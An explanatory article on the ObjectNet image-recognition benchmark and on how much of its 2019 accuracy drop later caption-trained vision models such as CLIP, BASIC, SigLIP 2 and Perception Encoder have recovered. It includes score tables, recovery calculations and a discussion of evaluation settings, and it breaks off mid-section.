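# How much of the ObjectNet accuracy drop large pretrained vision models have recovered

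## ObjectNet and the accuracy drop first reported in 2019

ObjectNet is a collection of 50,000 photographs of household objects used to test image-recognition software. A team from MIT and IBM released it in 2019, having paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, in unusual positions, from assigned angles and often in rooms where the objects do not belong. The leading image classifiers of the time, all trained on the older ImageNet dataset, were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet's pictures of the same kinds of object. Later models, trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, score far higher on ObjectNet. How much of the original drop they have recovered depends partly on how the 2019 test worked.

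### Image classifiers, ImageNet and the two accuracy figures

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and gives a score to every class on a fixed list, such as "teapot" or "hammer". Its answer is the class with the highest score. Training starts from a neural network with more or less random parameters (the numbers that determine its output) and gradually adjusts them, using many labelled photographs, until the scores agree with the labels. Nobody specifies what a teapot looks like, so the network can use anything in the photographs that helps to predict the label. If most of the teapots stand upright on kitchen tables, then an upright position and a kitchen table will raise the score for "teapot".

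For most of the 2010s, the labelled photographs came from ImageNet. The full database has over 14 million images, but "ImageNet" usually means the 1,000-class subset used in a yearly competition. This subset has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, according to ImageNet's download page. The organisers long kept the test labels secret, so researchers mostly report accuracy on the validation images.

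*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet's pictures were collected. The organisers searched for each class's synonyms on image search engines, in English and several other languages. They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, to vote on whether each result showed the class. The labels are accurate (a manual check of 1,500 test images found 5 errors), but the pictures are limited to those that people had chosen to put online.

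Each ImageNet picture has a single label, even if it shows several things, because labelling every object in more than a million images would have cost too much. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that contains both a strawberry and an apple, with nothing to indicate which of the two a classifier should name. To allow for such cases, they let classifiers make five guesses per picture. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose label is among the classifier's five highest-scoring classes, and top-1 accuracy is the share whose label is the highest-scoring class. If the five best guesses for the fruit picture are apple, bowl, strawberry, lemon and fig, in that order, the picture counts as a miss for top-1 and a hit for top-5.

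The competition made both figures standard in the field, according to the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025). Top-5 accuracy is more forgiving, sometimes too forgiving. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) points out that a classifier can list all five of ImageNet's turtle classes for any turtle and be sure to include the correct one.

### Building ObjectNet

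Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* because they thought the photographs people want to share are a skewed sample of what objects look like. In such photographs, chairs stand on their legs and face the camera, and plates sit in kitchens. To correct for this, they used a method from laboratory science, randomising whatever might confound the result. They randomised three properties, called controlled factors, which were the object's rotation, the camera's viewpoint and the room in the background.

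ObjectNet's creators began with a list of 420 common household objects. They removed 55 that were hard to move, unsafe, confusing, private or alive (such as beds, fire alarms, armbands, people and plants), and another 52 that too few homes contain, such as golf clubs. That left 313 classes, of which 113 are also in ImageNet. The 2019 comparison used only these overlap classes.

The photographers were 5,982 Mechanical Turk workers. A worker saw ten object names, picked one that was in the house or asked for ten more, and moved to a phone by scanning a code. The researchers showed rare objects more often than common ones, so that the collection would not fill up with whatever every household owns. The phone then gave a description of one to four words and deliberately no picture, since a sample picture would have nudged people towards objects that looked like it. (Forks and spoons were the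 exception. People could not agree on which side of a fork is the front, so the researchers drew rough sketches.)

The screen then showed a rectangular box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair. An animation rotated the box from the object's usual position to the one the worker had to reproduce. The worker carried the object to the assigned room, posed it by hand or propped it up, and lined it up with the box, now overlaid on the camera image. There were four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom, washroom), three viewpoints (from above, at 45 degrees, from the side) and 50 rotations. The rotations were spread evenly over a sphere, except that the researchers moved points near the equator or the poles onto them. Each object took about a minute and a half.

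ObjectNet's four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 rotations make 600 combinations, but the dataset has only about 160 images per class, so no class comes close to covering them all. The randomisation works across the dataset as a whole and does not guarantee that any particular object appears from every side.

The workers submitted 95,824 pictures, and the researchers discarded almost half, leaving 50,000. The largest group of rejects, 23% of all submissions, were photographs of screens, taken by people who did not own the object and had looked it up instead. Such pictures are very easy for models to classify, so keeping them would have raised the scores. Another 20% came from centralised workplaces where many workers would have shared the same few backgrounds, and about 10% had the wrong room or showed faces or private information. Some pictures had more than one of these problems. The researchers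 told the people who checked the remaining pictures to reject an image only when it plainly broke the instructions, because a stricter check would have favoured objects that are easy for humans to recognise. MIT News' *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world's best computer vision models* (2019) adds a source of difficulty unrelated to rotation, viewpoint or room: many of the photographs come from outside the United States, so ripe oranges may be green and clothes may have unfamiliar cuts.

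### Rules of use and admitted limits

ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using it to adjust the parameters of any model. Most datasets have training and test sets drawn from the same source, and the two can share regularities that no human would notice but a large network can exploit. Without a training set, models cannot learn such regularities from ObjectNet.

The third rule is meant to keep test images from leaking into training sets. Every picture has a thin red border, which testers must remove before giving the picture to a model, and anyone who posts an ObjectNet picture online must leave the border on. A researcher who finds a red-bordered picture among web images then knows that it belongs to a test set. Barbu and colleagues mention an earlier leak, in which a popular dataset of bird photographs turned out to share images with ImageNet. The precaution matters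 more for the later models, whose training sets come from the open web. The paper describes the border as one pixel wide, but it is two pixels wide in the original files, according to Hugging Face's *ObjectNet* page, which hosts a copy of the dataset, so a tester who removes only one pixel from each side leaves a red line around every picture.

Barbu and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits. The dataset contains only indoor objects that a person can pick up and turn, which excludes anything very large, very small, fixed to a wall or dangerous. Workers matched the requested rotation only to within about 20 degrees. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, thought that augmented-reality software on the phones could have produced much more accurate poses. Some objects are also harder to turn than others, so rotation still correlates with class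 in the finished dataset, although the design was meant to break such correlations. Some classes tend to have certain colours, and some objects appear in a person's hand more often than others. The instructions specified a room but not a place in it, and clutter was not controlled.

The researchers deliberately kept the pictures easy in other respects. Objects sit near the centre of the frame, and other things seldom cover them. The researchers wanted the test to be hard because of the three controlled factors and for as few other reasons as possible. Much of the later dispute about the drop is over whether they succeeded.

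### The 2019 result

Barbu and colleagues tested six classifiers that had been among the best of their time. The oldest was AlexNet, from 2012, and the newest were NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L, both from 2018. Between them came VGG-19 (2014), ResNet-152 (2016) and Inception-v4 (2017). All six are convolutional neural networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. They were trained on ImageNet and had no further training for this test. Barbu and colleagues call them "object detectors", but Borji notes that this term properly means programs that also find where each object is.

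The test used only the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, since a classifier with ImageNet's 1,000 classes has no output for ObjectNet's other 200. Borji later counted 18,574 of ObjectNet's 50,000 images in these shared classes. The test compared each model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the same 113 classes in ImageNet. These classes are slightly harder than the average ImageNet class, so a comparison with accuracy on all 1,000 classes would slightly overstate the drop.

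On that like-for-like basis, accuracy dropped by 40 to 45 percentage points, and the drop was about the same for top-1 and top-5 accuracy. Models that scored higher on ImageNet also scored higher on ObjectNet, but the gap between the two scores was about as large for the 2018 models as for the 2012 one. MIT News reported a fall from "a high of 97 percent" on ImageNet to 50 to 55% on ObjectNet. Those must be top-5 figures, since no model of the time came near 97% top-1 accuracy.

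The paper gives the drop as "40-45%" without specifying whether this means percentage points or a proportion of the original score. The two readings nearly coincide for a model that originally scored 97%, but they differ for weaker scores. ResNet-152 got 29% top-1 on ObjectNet's overlap classes. A proportional drop of 40 to 45% would put its ImageNet score at about 50%, which is far too low for this network. A drop of 40 to 45 percentage points would put it at 69 to 74%, which is plausible, and MIT News explicitly describes the drop in percentage points.

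Accuracy varied widely between classes. ResNet-152 correctly named plungers, safety pins and drills 60 to 80% of the time, but French presses, pitchers and plates less than 5% of the time. Barbu and colleagues traced most of the drop to the three controlled factors. For each factor, accuracy differed by 15 to 20 points between the best and worst settings. Borji objected that the models had learned from pictures of single objects and that cluttered scenes alone might account for the drop.

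### The fine-tuning test

Barbu and colleagues made one exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet. They wanted to test whether accuracy dropped simply because the pictures look different, having been taken with phone cameras and in places like dim bedrooms, in which case any model should adapt after seeing a few. They retrained only the last layer of ResNet-152, which turns the network's internal description of an image into class scores, and left everything before it frozen. (A simple classifier on top of a frozen network is called a linear probe.) They did this for the overlap classes and again for all 313.

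| ObjectNet training images per class | Top-1, 113 overlap classes | Top-1, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | not applicable |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

Barbu and colleagues considered these gains small. Eight images per class raised top-1 accuracy by 10 points on ObjectNet, compared with about 37 points on 11 other datasets in an earlier survey by Simon Kornblith and colleagues. They concluded that ObjectNet is difficult because of its controls, not the particular look of its pictures. If a model could learn the new look from a few examples, as it does on other datasets, its scores should have risen much more.

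The comparison is loose because ResNet-152 had already trained on at least 732 ImageNet pictures of each overlap class, so it had less to gain from eight more images than a model that was new to its classes. The gain is also not that small. Accuracy rose from 29% to 50% with 64 pictures per class and most of the network untouched, which recovers roughly half of a drop of 40 to 45 points. The figures for all 313 classes are better evidence for the authors' view, since going from 16 to 64 images added only three points. But because the earlier layers were frozen, the experiment can only show that the features ResNet-152 had learned from ImageNet were a poor basis for recognising these objects, not whether a network that learned its features from other pictures would have the same trouble.

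The 2019 ObjectNet paper said that more data helps, "but the benefits eventually saturate", and cited earlier work in which accuracy grew only with the logarithm of dataset size. No model since AlexNet had made a large jump on ObjectNet, while people scored around 95% in a preliminary check. The paper suggested that the next large improvement might come from architectural changes that deal directly with viewpoint, rotation and background. Dan Gutfreund, a co-author, told MIT News that such notions "are not built into the architecture" of models at the time. His colleague Boris Katz said that training them on more data brought diminishing returns.

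The models that later raised ObjectNet scores most visibly had no special mechanism for rotating objects in space, although it was reasonable in 2019 to expect that they would need one. They differed from earlier models in their training data and training task.

### Learning from captions

The new task is called contrastive image-text pretraining. Its best-known early example is CLIP, a family of models from OpenAI. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained these models on 400 million pairs of internet images and their accompanying text. To cover many subjects, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each.

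CLIP has two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. CLIP is trained to make a picture's vector point in the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from the vectors of other captions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how well they agree, and it is 1 when they point the same way.

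At each step the procedure takes a batch of *N* pictures with their *N* captions and computes the similarity of every picture to every caption. Write *s*(*i*, *j*) for the similarity of picture *i* to caption *j*, and *k* for a scaling factor that the model also learns. The penalty for picture *i* is then

−log [ exp(*k*·*s*(*i*, *i*)) / Σⱼ exp(*k*·*s*(*i*, *j*)) ]

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption out of all *N*, so the penalty is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as wrong captions score higher. A second penalty does the same for each caption against all the pictures, and training lowers the average of the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so every picture had to match its own caption better than 32,767 wrong ones. In their trials, learning from the same data by predicting the exact words of each caption was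 much slower.

A model of this kind needs no fixed list of classes. To classify a photograph of a teapot lying on its side on a bed, the tester writes one sentence per class ("A photo of a teapot.", "A photo of a pitcher." and "A photo of a helmet."), then runs the sentences through the text encoder and the photograph through the image encoder. If the photograph's similarity to the three sentences is 0.29, 0.24 and 0.21, the model chooses "teapot". With a scaling factor of 100, the maximum that CLIP's makers allowed, it gives "teapot" a probability of about 99% among the three. This method is called zero-shot classification because the model chooses the class whose written name best matches the image without training on labelled examples from the test's classes.

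Radford and colleagues call a test "zero-shot" when the model has not trained on the dataset being tested, and ObjectNet scores are zero-shot in this sense. The model may still have trained on images of the same kinds of objects. The 400 million captioned pictures in its training data surely include many teapots, for example.

The wording of CLIP's text prompts also affects its accuracy. A class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine, and ObjectNet's ambiguous names include "nail", "match" and "iron". Putting the name into "A photo of a ..." instead of using it alone raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 such phrasings added another 3.5. With these prompts, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This matched the original ResNet-50, although CLIP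 used none of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

Five of the eight CLIP models that Radford and colleagues trained use modified ResNets as their image encoders, the same family as the network in the 2019 fine-tuning test. The other three use Vision Transformers, a general-purpose design that divides an image into patches. After resizing the training images, the procedure's only change was to crop a random square from each. It did not rotate images to make the models less sensitive to rotation.

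## Published scores of large pretrained models

The best CLIP model has a top-1 accuracy of 72.3% on ObjectNet and 76.2% on ImageNet, a drop of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 40 to 45 for the classifiers of 2019. Google, Meta and others have since built larger, similar models. In 2025 the best of these reached 88% on ObjectNet, about three points higher than their ImageNet accuracy.

### The models after CLIP

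Google's ALIGN appeared in early 2021, a few weeks after CLIP, and was trained on the same contrastive task. It used about 1.7 billion pairs of images and web text, more than four times as many as CLIP, though the text is noisier. ALIGN scores within 0.2 points of CLIP on both ImageNet and ObjectNet.

BASIC, also from Google, uses the same method at a much larger scale. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning*, by Pham, Dai and colleagues, describes a dataset of 6.6 billion image-text pairs, 16 times as many as CLIP had. The largest BASIC model has 3 billion parameters, 3.75 times as many as the largest earlier model of this kind. The researchers also doubled CLIP's batch size to 65,536, which means the model has to rule out twice as many wrong captions for each picture during training. Batches this large did not fit in the available chips' memory, so the researchers discarded many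 intermediate results and recomputed them later.

*LiT* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trains the image encoder before the text encoder, whereas CLIP trains both together from scratch. The method, short for "locked-image tuning", starts with an image encoder already trained to classify pictures from JFT-3B, a private Google collection of roughly three billion labelled images. The researchers froze this encoder and trained only the text encoder, on 4 billion image-text pairs, until its vectors lined up with the image encoder's. In a comparison of training methods on the same pairs, zero-shot ImageNet accuracy was 70.1% with the pretrained image encoder frozen, 57.2% when it was trained further and 50.6% when both encoders started from scratch. The team also removed near-duplicates of test pictures from the training pairs, so leaked ObjectNet images are an unlikely explanation for LiT's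 score. The final version of the paper, from 2022, reports 85.2% on ImageNet and 82.5% on ObjectNet, up from 84.5% and 81.1% in the first version.

Three later models are CoCa (2022), which also learns to write captions; ViT-22B (2023), an image encoder with about 22 billion parameters that Google combined with LiT's method; and EVA-CLIP-18B (2024), whose image encoder has 17.5 billion parameters. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) list the scores of all three in *Perception Encoder*, next to those of their own model of the same name, built at Meta. The model keeps CLIP's contrastive task and learned first from 5.4 billion image-text pairs, then from 22 million videos with machine-written captions. Training on the videos also improved its accuracy on still images, from 87.1% to 88.2% on ObjectNet but only from 85.2% to 85.4% on ImageNet.

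SigLIP 2, from Google DeepMind, comes closest to Perception Encoder's score. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps the training task of an earlier model, SigLIP, in which the model answers a yes-or-no question about every possible pairing of a picture and a caption, rather than picking the right caption out of a batch. It adds other tasks, such as writing captions and filling in hidden parts of pictures. The training data come from a collection of 10 billion images with text in 109 languages, though nine-tenths of the pairs used are from English web pages. Perception Encoder's image encoder has 1.9 billion parameters and SigLIP 2's has 1.1 billion, so both are less than a tenth the size of ViT-22B.

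*Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP* describes models that the non-profit LAION trained on a public set of two billion image-caption pairs. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a Meta model that learned from pictures alone. It has no text encoder of its own to match class names with pictures, so the test requires a linear probe, which the researchers trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures. They also trained probes for several other encoders, including Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2.

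### Scores from 2021 to 2025

The table gives top-1 accuracies in per cent, for all 1,000 classes on ImageNet and for the 113 overlap classes on ObjectNet. The drop is the ImageNet score minus the ObjectNet score, in percentage points, so a negative drop means the model does better on ObjectNet.

| Year | Model | Classifier | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Drop | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
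| 2021 | CLIP | zero-shot | 76.2 | 72.3 | 3.9 | Radford and colleagues |
| 2021 | ALIGN | zero-shot | 76.4 | 72.2 | 4.2 | Pham and colleagues |
| 2021 | BASIC | zero-shot | 85.7 | 82.3 | 3.4 | Pham and colleagues |
| 2022 | LiT | zero-shot | 85.2 | 82.5 | 2.7 | Zhai and colleagues |
| 2022 | CoCa | zero-shot | 86.3 | 82.7 | 3.6 | Bolya and colleagues |
| 2023 | OpenCLIP G/14 | zero-shot | 80.1 | 73.0 | 7.1 | LAION |
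| 2023 | ViT-22B with LiT | zero-shot | 85.9 | 87.6 | −1.7 | Bolya and colleagues |
| 2024 | EVA-CLIP-18B | zero-shot | 83.8 | 82.2 | 1.6 | Bolya and colleagues |
| 2025 | SigLIP 2 | zero-shot | 85.0 | 88.0 | −3.0 | Tschannen and colleagues |
| 2025 | Perception Encoder | zero-shot | 85.4 | 88.2 | −2.8 | Bolya and colleagues |
| 2023 | ViT-22B | trained on ImageNet | 89.5 | 74.3 | 15.2 | *DINOv3* |
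| 2023 | DINOv2 | trained on ImageNet | 87.3 | 66.4 | 20.9 | *DINOv3* |
| 2025 | SigLIP 2 | trained on ImageNet | 89.1 | 78.6 | 10.5 | *DINOv3* |
| 2025 | Perception Encoder | trained on ImageNet | 89.3 | 80.2 | 9.1 | *DINOv3* |
| 2025 | DINOv3 | trained on ImageNet | 88.4 | 79.0 | 9.4 | *DINOv3* |

The figures for CoCa, EVA-CLIP-18B and both versions of ViT-22B are second-hand, taken from later papers. The ImageNet-trained score for ViT-22B follows a slightly different procedure from the other four. ALIGN's ObjectNet score is also second-hand and comes from the BASIC paper. Zhai and colleagues gave no ObjectNet score for ALIGN in their own comparison.

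The newest scores date from August 2025. A current model could probably beat 88%, but there seem to be no published ObjectNet results from 2026. Papers on new encoders do not always include ObjectNet among their main results. *Meta CLIP 2* (Chuang et al., 2025), for example, emphasises ImageNet and multilingual tests. There also seems to be no published ObjectNet score for any general chat model that accepts images, such as the GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

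LAION's model is an exception to the general trend. It uses CLIP's method with more training pairs and beats CLIP by 3.9 points on ImageNet, but by only 0.7 on ObjectNet, so its accuracy drop is almost twice as large as CLIP's.

The smallest SigLIP 2 image encoder has 86 million parameters. With the coarsest patches (32 pixels wide), it scores 74.0% on ImageNet and 66.1% on ObjectNet, more than twice the 29% that ResNet-152 scored on ObjectNet in the 2019 test. This 7.9-point drop shrinks and then reverses as SigLIP 2 models grow. A 303-million-parameter encoder scores 0.5 points higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, and the largest encoder scores 3.0 points higher. When Tschannen and colleagues raised the image resolution from 224 to 512 pixels for a small encoder with finer patches, ImageNet accuracy rose by 3.0 points and ObjectNet accuracy by 4.2.

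### Zero-shot scores and classifiers trained on ImageNet

The table lists SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder twice, once with a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels and once without. The trained classifier raises Perception Encoder's ImageNet accuracy from 85.4% to 89.3% but lowers its ObjectNet accuracy from 88.2% to 80.2%. SigLIP 2 also gains 4.1 points on ImageNet and loses 9.4 on ObjectNet.

Part of the loss may come from the list of possible answers, since the trained classifier has 1,000 outputs while a zero-shot test can be limited to the 113 overlap classes. An experiment by Radford and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing two classifiers built on the same CLIP model: a zero-shot classifier made from ImageNet's class names and a linear probe trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures. The probe was 9.2 points more accurate on ImageNet, at 85.4%, but 3.8 points less accurate on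 ObjectNet. Both classifiers used the same list of classes, so the list cannot explain the fall.

OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP: Connecting text and images*, compares models trained for a benchmark to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past papers. The analogy fits these results, since the trained classifier had seen over a million ImageNet images but did no better on average across seven other datasets. Radford and colleagues were more careful in the paper, where they asked whether the classifier was exploiting regularities specific to ImageNet and wrote that they had no confident answer.

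The kind of classifier therefore matters a great deal when comparing models. Perception Encoder's 88.2% is well above DINOv3's 79.0%, but with the same kind of classifier as DINOv3, Perception Encoder scores 80.2% and SigLIP 2 scores 78.6%. DINOv3, which was trained without captions, thus roughly matches the best caption-trained models. Some other models trained only on images do much worse. DINOv3's predecessor, DINOv2, scores 66.4% on ObjectNet, and a similar encoder called Franca scores 54.5%, although both score around 85 to 87% on ImageNet.

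### Recovery measured by the remaining drop

The simplest way to measure the recovered share is to compare a model's accuracy drop with the drop in 2019. If *I* is a model's ImageNet accuracy and *O* its ObjectNet accuracy, and 42.5 is the midpoint of the 2019 range of 40 to 45 points, then

recovered share = [42.5 − (*I* − *O*)] / 42.5

CLIP's drop, *I* − *O*, is 76.2 − 72.3 = 3.9 points. That is 38.6 points less than 42.5, the midpoint of the 2019 range, so CLIP recovers 38.6 / 42.5, or about 91%, of the drop. Using the ends of the range changes this little, since a starting drop of 40 points gives 90% and one of 45 gives 91%. LiT's drop is 85.2 − 82.5 = 2.7 points, a recovery of 39.8 / 42.5, or about 94%.

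By this measure BASIC has recovered 92% of the drop, hardly more than CLIP, although it is ten points more accurate on ObjectNet. The drop is the difference between the ImageNet and ObjectNet scores, and BASIC is also 9.5 points more accurate on ImageNet. Its drop is therefore only half a point smaller than CLIP's, which is about 1% of the original 42.5 points.

Improving on ImageNet can even make a model look worse on this measure. Tschannen and colleagues compare MetaCLIP and DFN, among others, at the same model size and image resolution. MetaCLIP scores 79.2% on ImageNet and 74.6% on ObjectNet, while DFN scores 82.2% and 74.8%. DFN is at least as good on both, but its drop is 7.4 points instead of 4.6, so its recovered share is 83% instead of 89%. DFN's makers selected its training images with a filter trained partly on ImageNet, which may have helped it on ImageNet in particular. Bolya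 and colleagues describe JFT-3B, the Google dataset used to train several of the other models, as "likely tuned for ImageNet".

SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder both come out at about 107%, probably because their ObjectNet and ImageNet scores are not quite comparable. Otherwise, the figure would mean that they classify randomly rotated objects in odd rooms more accurately than ordinary web photographs. The 2019 test used the same 113 classes for both datasets, whereas the later papers compare accuracy on ObjectNet's 113 classes with accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include many similar breeds of dog. When Bolya and colleagues tested Perception Encoder on all 313 ObjectNet classes, its accuracy was 79.0%.

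ImageNet's labels are another part of the explanation. They allow only one answer per picture, but a corrected set called ReaL accepts more than one where appropriate. SigLIP 2 scores 88.5% on ImageNet with the ReaL labels and 85.0% with the original ones, so its ObjectNet score is 0.5 points lower than the first figure and 3.0 points higher than the second. The choice of labels can therefore produce a difference of a few points in either direction. This matters for differences as small as CLIP's 3.9 points and LiT's 2.7, but not for the drops of 40 to 45 points reported in 2019.

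### Models with the same ImageNet accuracy

Another way to measure recovery is to compare a pretrained model with an older one that has the same ImageNet accuracy, so that any difference on ObjectNet cannot come from one model being better at ImageNet. Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with ResNet-101, a conventional network trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures. Both score 76.2% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet ResNet-101 scores 32.6% and CLIP scores 72.3%.

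ResNet-101 therefore drops by 76.2 − 32.6 = 43.6 points, in line with the 2019 result. CLIP scores 72.3 − 32.6 = 39.7 points higher on ObjectNet, so it recovers about 91% of the drop (39.7 / 43.6). This agrees with the previous figure for CLIP, which is not very surprising because the two calculations differ only in the starting drop (43.6 points for ResNet-101 here, a typical value of 42.5 before).

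The 39.7 points are a rough measure of CLIP's effective robustness, the amount by which a model's accuracy under distribution shift exceeds what its ImageNet accuracy would predict. A proper measurement bases that prediction on many ordinary models instead of one. Rohan Taori and colleagues did this in 2020 and found that accuracy on shifted datasets rises predictably with ImageNet accuracy. The relation is nearly linear if one converts each accuracy *p* to its logit, log[*p* / (1 − *p*)].

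BASIC has no such counterpart in the comparison, but the same method gives a rough estimate. ResNet-101's odds of a right answer are 76.2 to 23.8 (3.20) on ImageNet and 32.6 to 67.4 (0.48) on ObjectNet, so they fall by a factor of 6.6. The estimate assumes that the odds fall by the same factor for a better model trained only on ImageNet, which means that Taori's line has a slope of one. A model with BASIC's 85.7% on ImageNet has odds of 5.99, which would fall to 0.91 on ObjectNet. That is an accuracy of 47.5%, a drop of 38.2 points. BASIC actually scores 82.3% on ObjectNet, 34.8 points above the prediction, so it recovers 34.8 of the 38.2 points, again about 91%.

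A model that Zhai and colleagues built from public data scores almost 18 points lower than CLIP on ObjectNet, though the two have nearly the same ImageNet score. Its image encoder was trained on the full ImageNet database, which has thousands of classes, and its text encoder on some 25 million public image-text pairs. It scores 75.7% on ImageNet and 54.5% on ObjectNet. In the same table, ResNet-50 scores 75.8% on ImageNet and 26.5% on ObjectNet, so the model recovers 28.0 of ResNet-50's 49.3 lost points, or 57%. Both this model and CLIP classify pictures by matching them to class names instead of using a fixed set of outputs, so that method alone cannot explain CLIP's result.

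### CLIP's figure of "up to 75%"

When OpenAI announced CLIP, it said the model closes the "robustness gap" by up to 75%. This figure is not comparable to the 91% above because it refers to an average over seven test sets, including ObjectNet. The others include sketches, artistic renditions, video frames, and photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong.

CLIP's advantage over ResNet-101 varies a lot between them:

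| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (new pictures collected in the same way as ImageNet's) | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because a classifier failed on them) | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

ImageNetV2 and ImageNet Sketch cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the drop on each is 76.2 minus the model's score. On ImageNetV2, ResNet-101 drops by 11.9 points and CLIP by 6.1, so CLIP closes about half of the gap. It closes about 69% of the gap on ImageNet Sketch and 91% on ObjectNet. The ObjectNet result is one of CLIP's best, and its average across the test sets is lower.

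Radford and colleagues also used a different baseline, comparing each test set with ImageNet accuracy on the matching classes rather than on all 1,000. This matters most for ImageNet-R, which has only 200 classes. CLIP scores 88.9% on ImageNet-R and 76.2% on the full ImageNet, so subtracting one from the other would suggest that it classifies paintings and cartoons more accurately than photographs. On the matching classes, its ImageNet accuracy is higher than 76.2%, and more of a gap remains. "Up to" means that 75% is the largest reduction among the CLIP models, not a typical one. The figure is a fair summary of CLIP's robustness to many kinds of change, but it is not the share of the ObjectNet drop that CLIP recovered.

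### Distance to human accuracy

Both calculations for ObjectNet above use a model's own ImageNet score, or that of a similar model, as the target. A third approach uses human accuracy on ObjectNet, which was 95% in a preliminary check by the dataset's creators. ResNet-152 scored 29% in 2019, 66 points below that. CLIP, at 72.3%, recovers 43.3 of those points, or about 66%. BASIC, at 82.3%, recovers 53.3, or about 81%.

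| Model (zero-shot) | ObjectNet accuracy | Share of the 42.5-point drop recovered | Share of the distance from 29% to 95% covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 72.3 | 91% | 66% |
| ALIGN | 72.2 | 90% | 65% |
| BASIC | 82.3 | 92% | 81% |
| LiT | 82.5 | 94% | 81% |
| SigLIP 2 | 88.0 | 107% | 89% |
| Perception Encoder | 88.2 | 107% | 90% |

The two shares can differ widely because a model can do equally badly on both datasets. A model that scored 60% on both ImageNet and ObjectNet would have no accuracy drop and a recovered share of 100%, but it would have covered only 31 of the 66 points needed to reach human accuracy, or 47%. CLIP is a milder example. It makes nearly as many mistakes on ImageNet as on ObjectNet, so most of its ObjectNet mistakes no longer reflect a special difficulty with that dataset.

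Progress after CLIP is much easier to see in the error rate on ObjectNet, which fell from 27.7% for CLIP to 11.8% for Perception Encoder. The starting accuracy is uncertain, because Radford and colleagues' 32.6% for ResNet-101 is higher than the 29% that Barbu and colleagues found for the deeper ResNet-152, and the two teams probably ran the test differently. Starting from 32.6% would lower the share of the drop recovered by CLIP from 66% to 64% and leave Perception Encoder's at 89%. The 95% estimate of human accuracy matters more for the best models. If it is right, Perception Encoder still makes more than twice as many mistakes as people do, but if people can recognise only 90% of the pictures, the model has almost caught up with them.

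## Effects of label mapping, class lists and image preparation

A model's ObjectNet score can depend on which photographs the tester includes, which answers the model may give, what the classes are called and how the tester fits each photograph into the model's square input. The CLIP, BASIC and LiT evaluations did not all use the same settings. For CLIP, changing the class names moves ObjectNet accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, more than half of its 3.9-point accuracy drop.

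### Scoring 113 or 313 classes

Testers can evaluate an ImageNet classifier only on the 113 ObjectNet classes that overlap with ImageNet, but they can evaluate a zero-shot model on all 313 by supplying the other 200 class names. Bolya and colleagues report that Perception Encoder scores 88.2% on the overlapping classes and 79.0% on all 313.

The longer test adds about 31,400 photographs of other objects. It also gives the model 200 more possible wrong answers for every photograph, including the original 18,574. Some of the class names Barbu and colleagues list are close in meaning, such as "blouse" and "dress shirt", or "binder" and "document folder".

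Adding class names can't raise a model's accuracy on the original photographs, because a name that scores higher than 312 others also scores higher than any 112 of them. Perception Encoder's accuracy on those photographs is therefore at most 88.2% in the longer test, so it must classify at least 73.6% of the added photographs correctly to reach 79.0% over all 50,000. If it classifies exactly 73.6% correctly, the overall drop comes entirely from the added objects being harder, while any higher figure means the longer list also lowered its accuracy on the original photographs.

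The 313-class score is a broader test of recognition, but it has no matching ImageNet score, so it gives no accuracy drop.

### Allowing 1,000 answers or only those that fit

For an ImageNet classifier, the tester also needs a label mapping, a rule that turns ImageNet answers into ObjectNet classes. Suppose that a photograph shows a chair lying on its side on a washroom floor, next to a washbasin. Its ObjectNet label is "chair". An ImageNet classifier might give these (invented) probabilities:

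| ImageNet class | Probability | Matching ObjectNet class |
|---|---|---|
| washbasin | 0.34 | none |
| folding chair | 0.22 | chair |
| bucket | 0.17 | bucket |
| rocking chair | 0.08 | chair |
| all other classes together | 0.19 | various |

If all 1,000 classes are allowed, the classifier mislabels the chair as "washbasin". If the tester ignores classes with no ObjectNet counterpart, the top prediction is "folding chair", which counts as correct because it maps to "chair".

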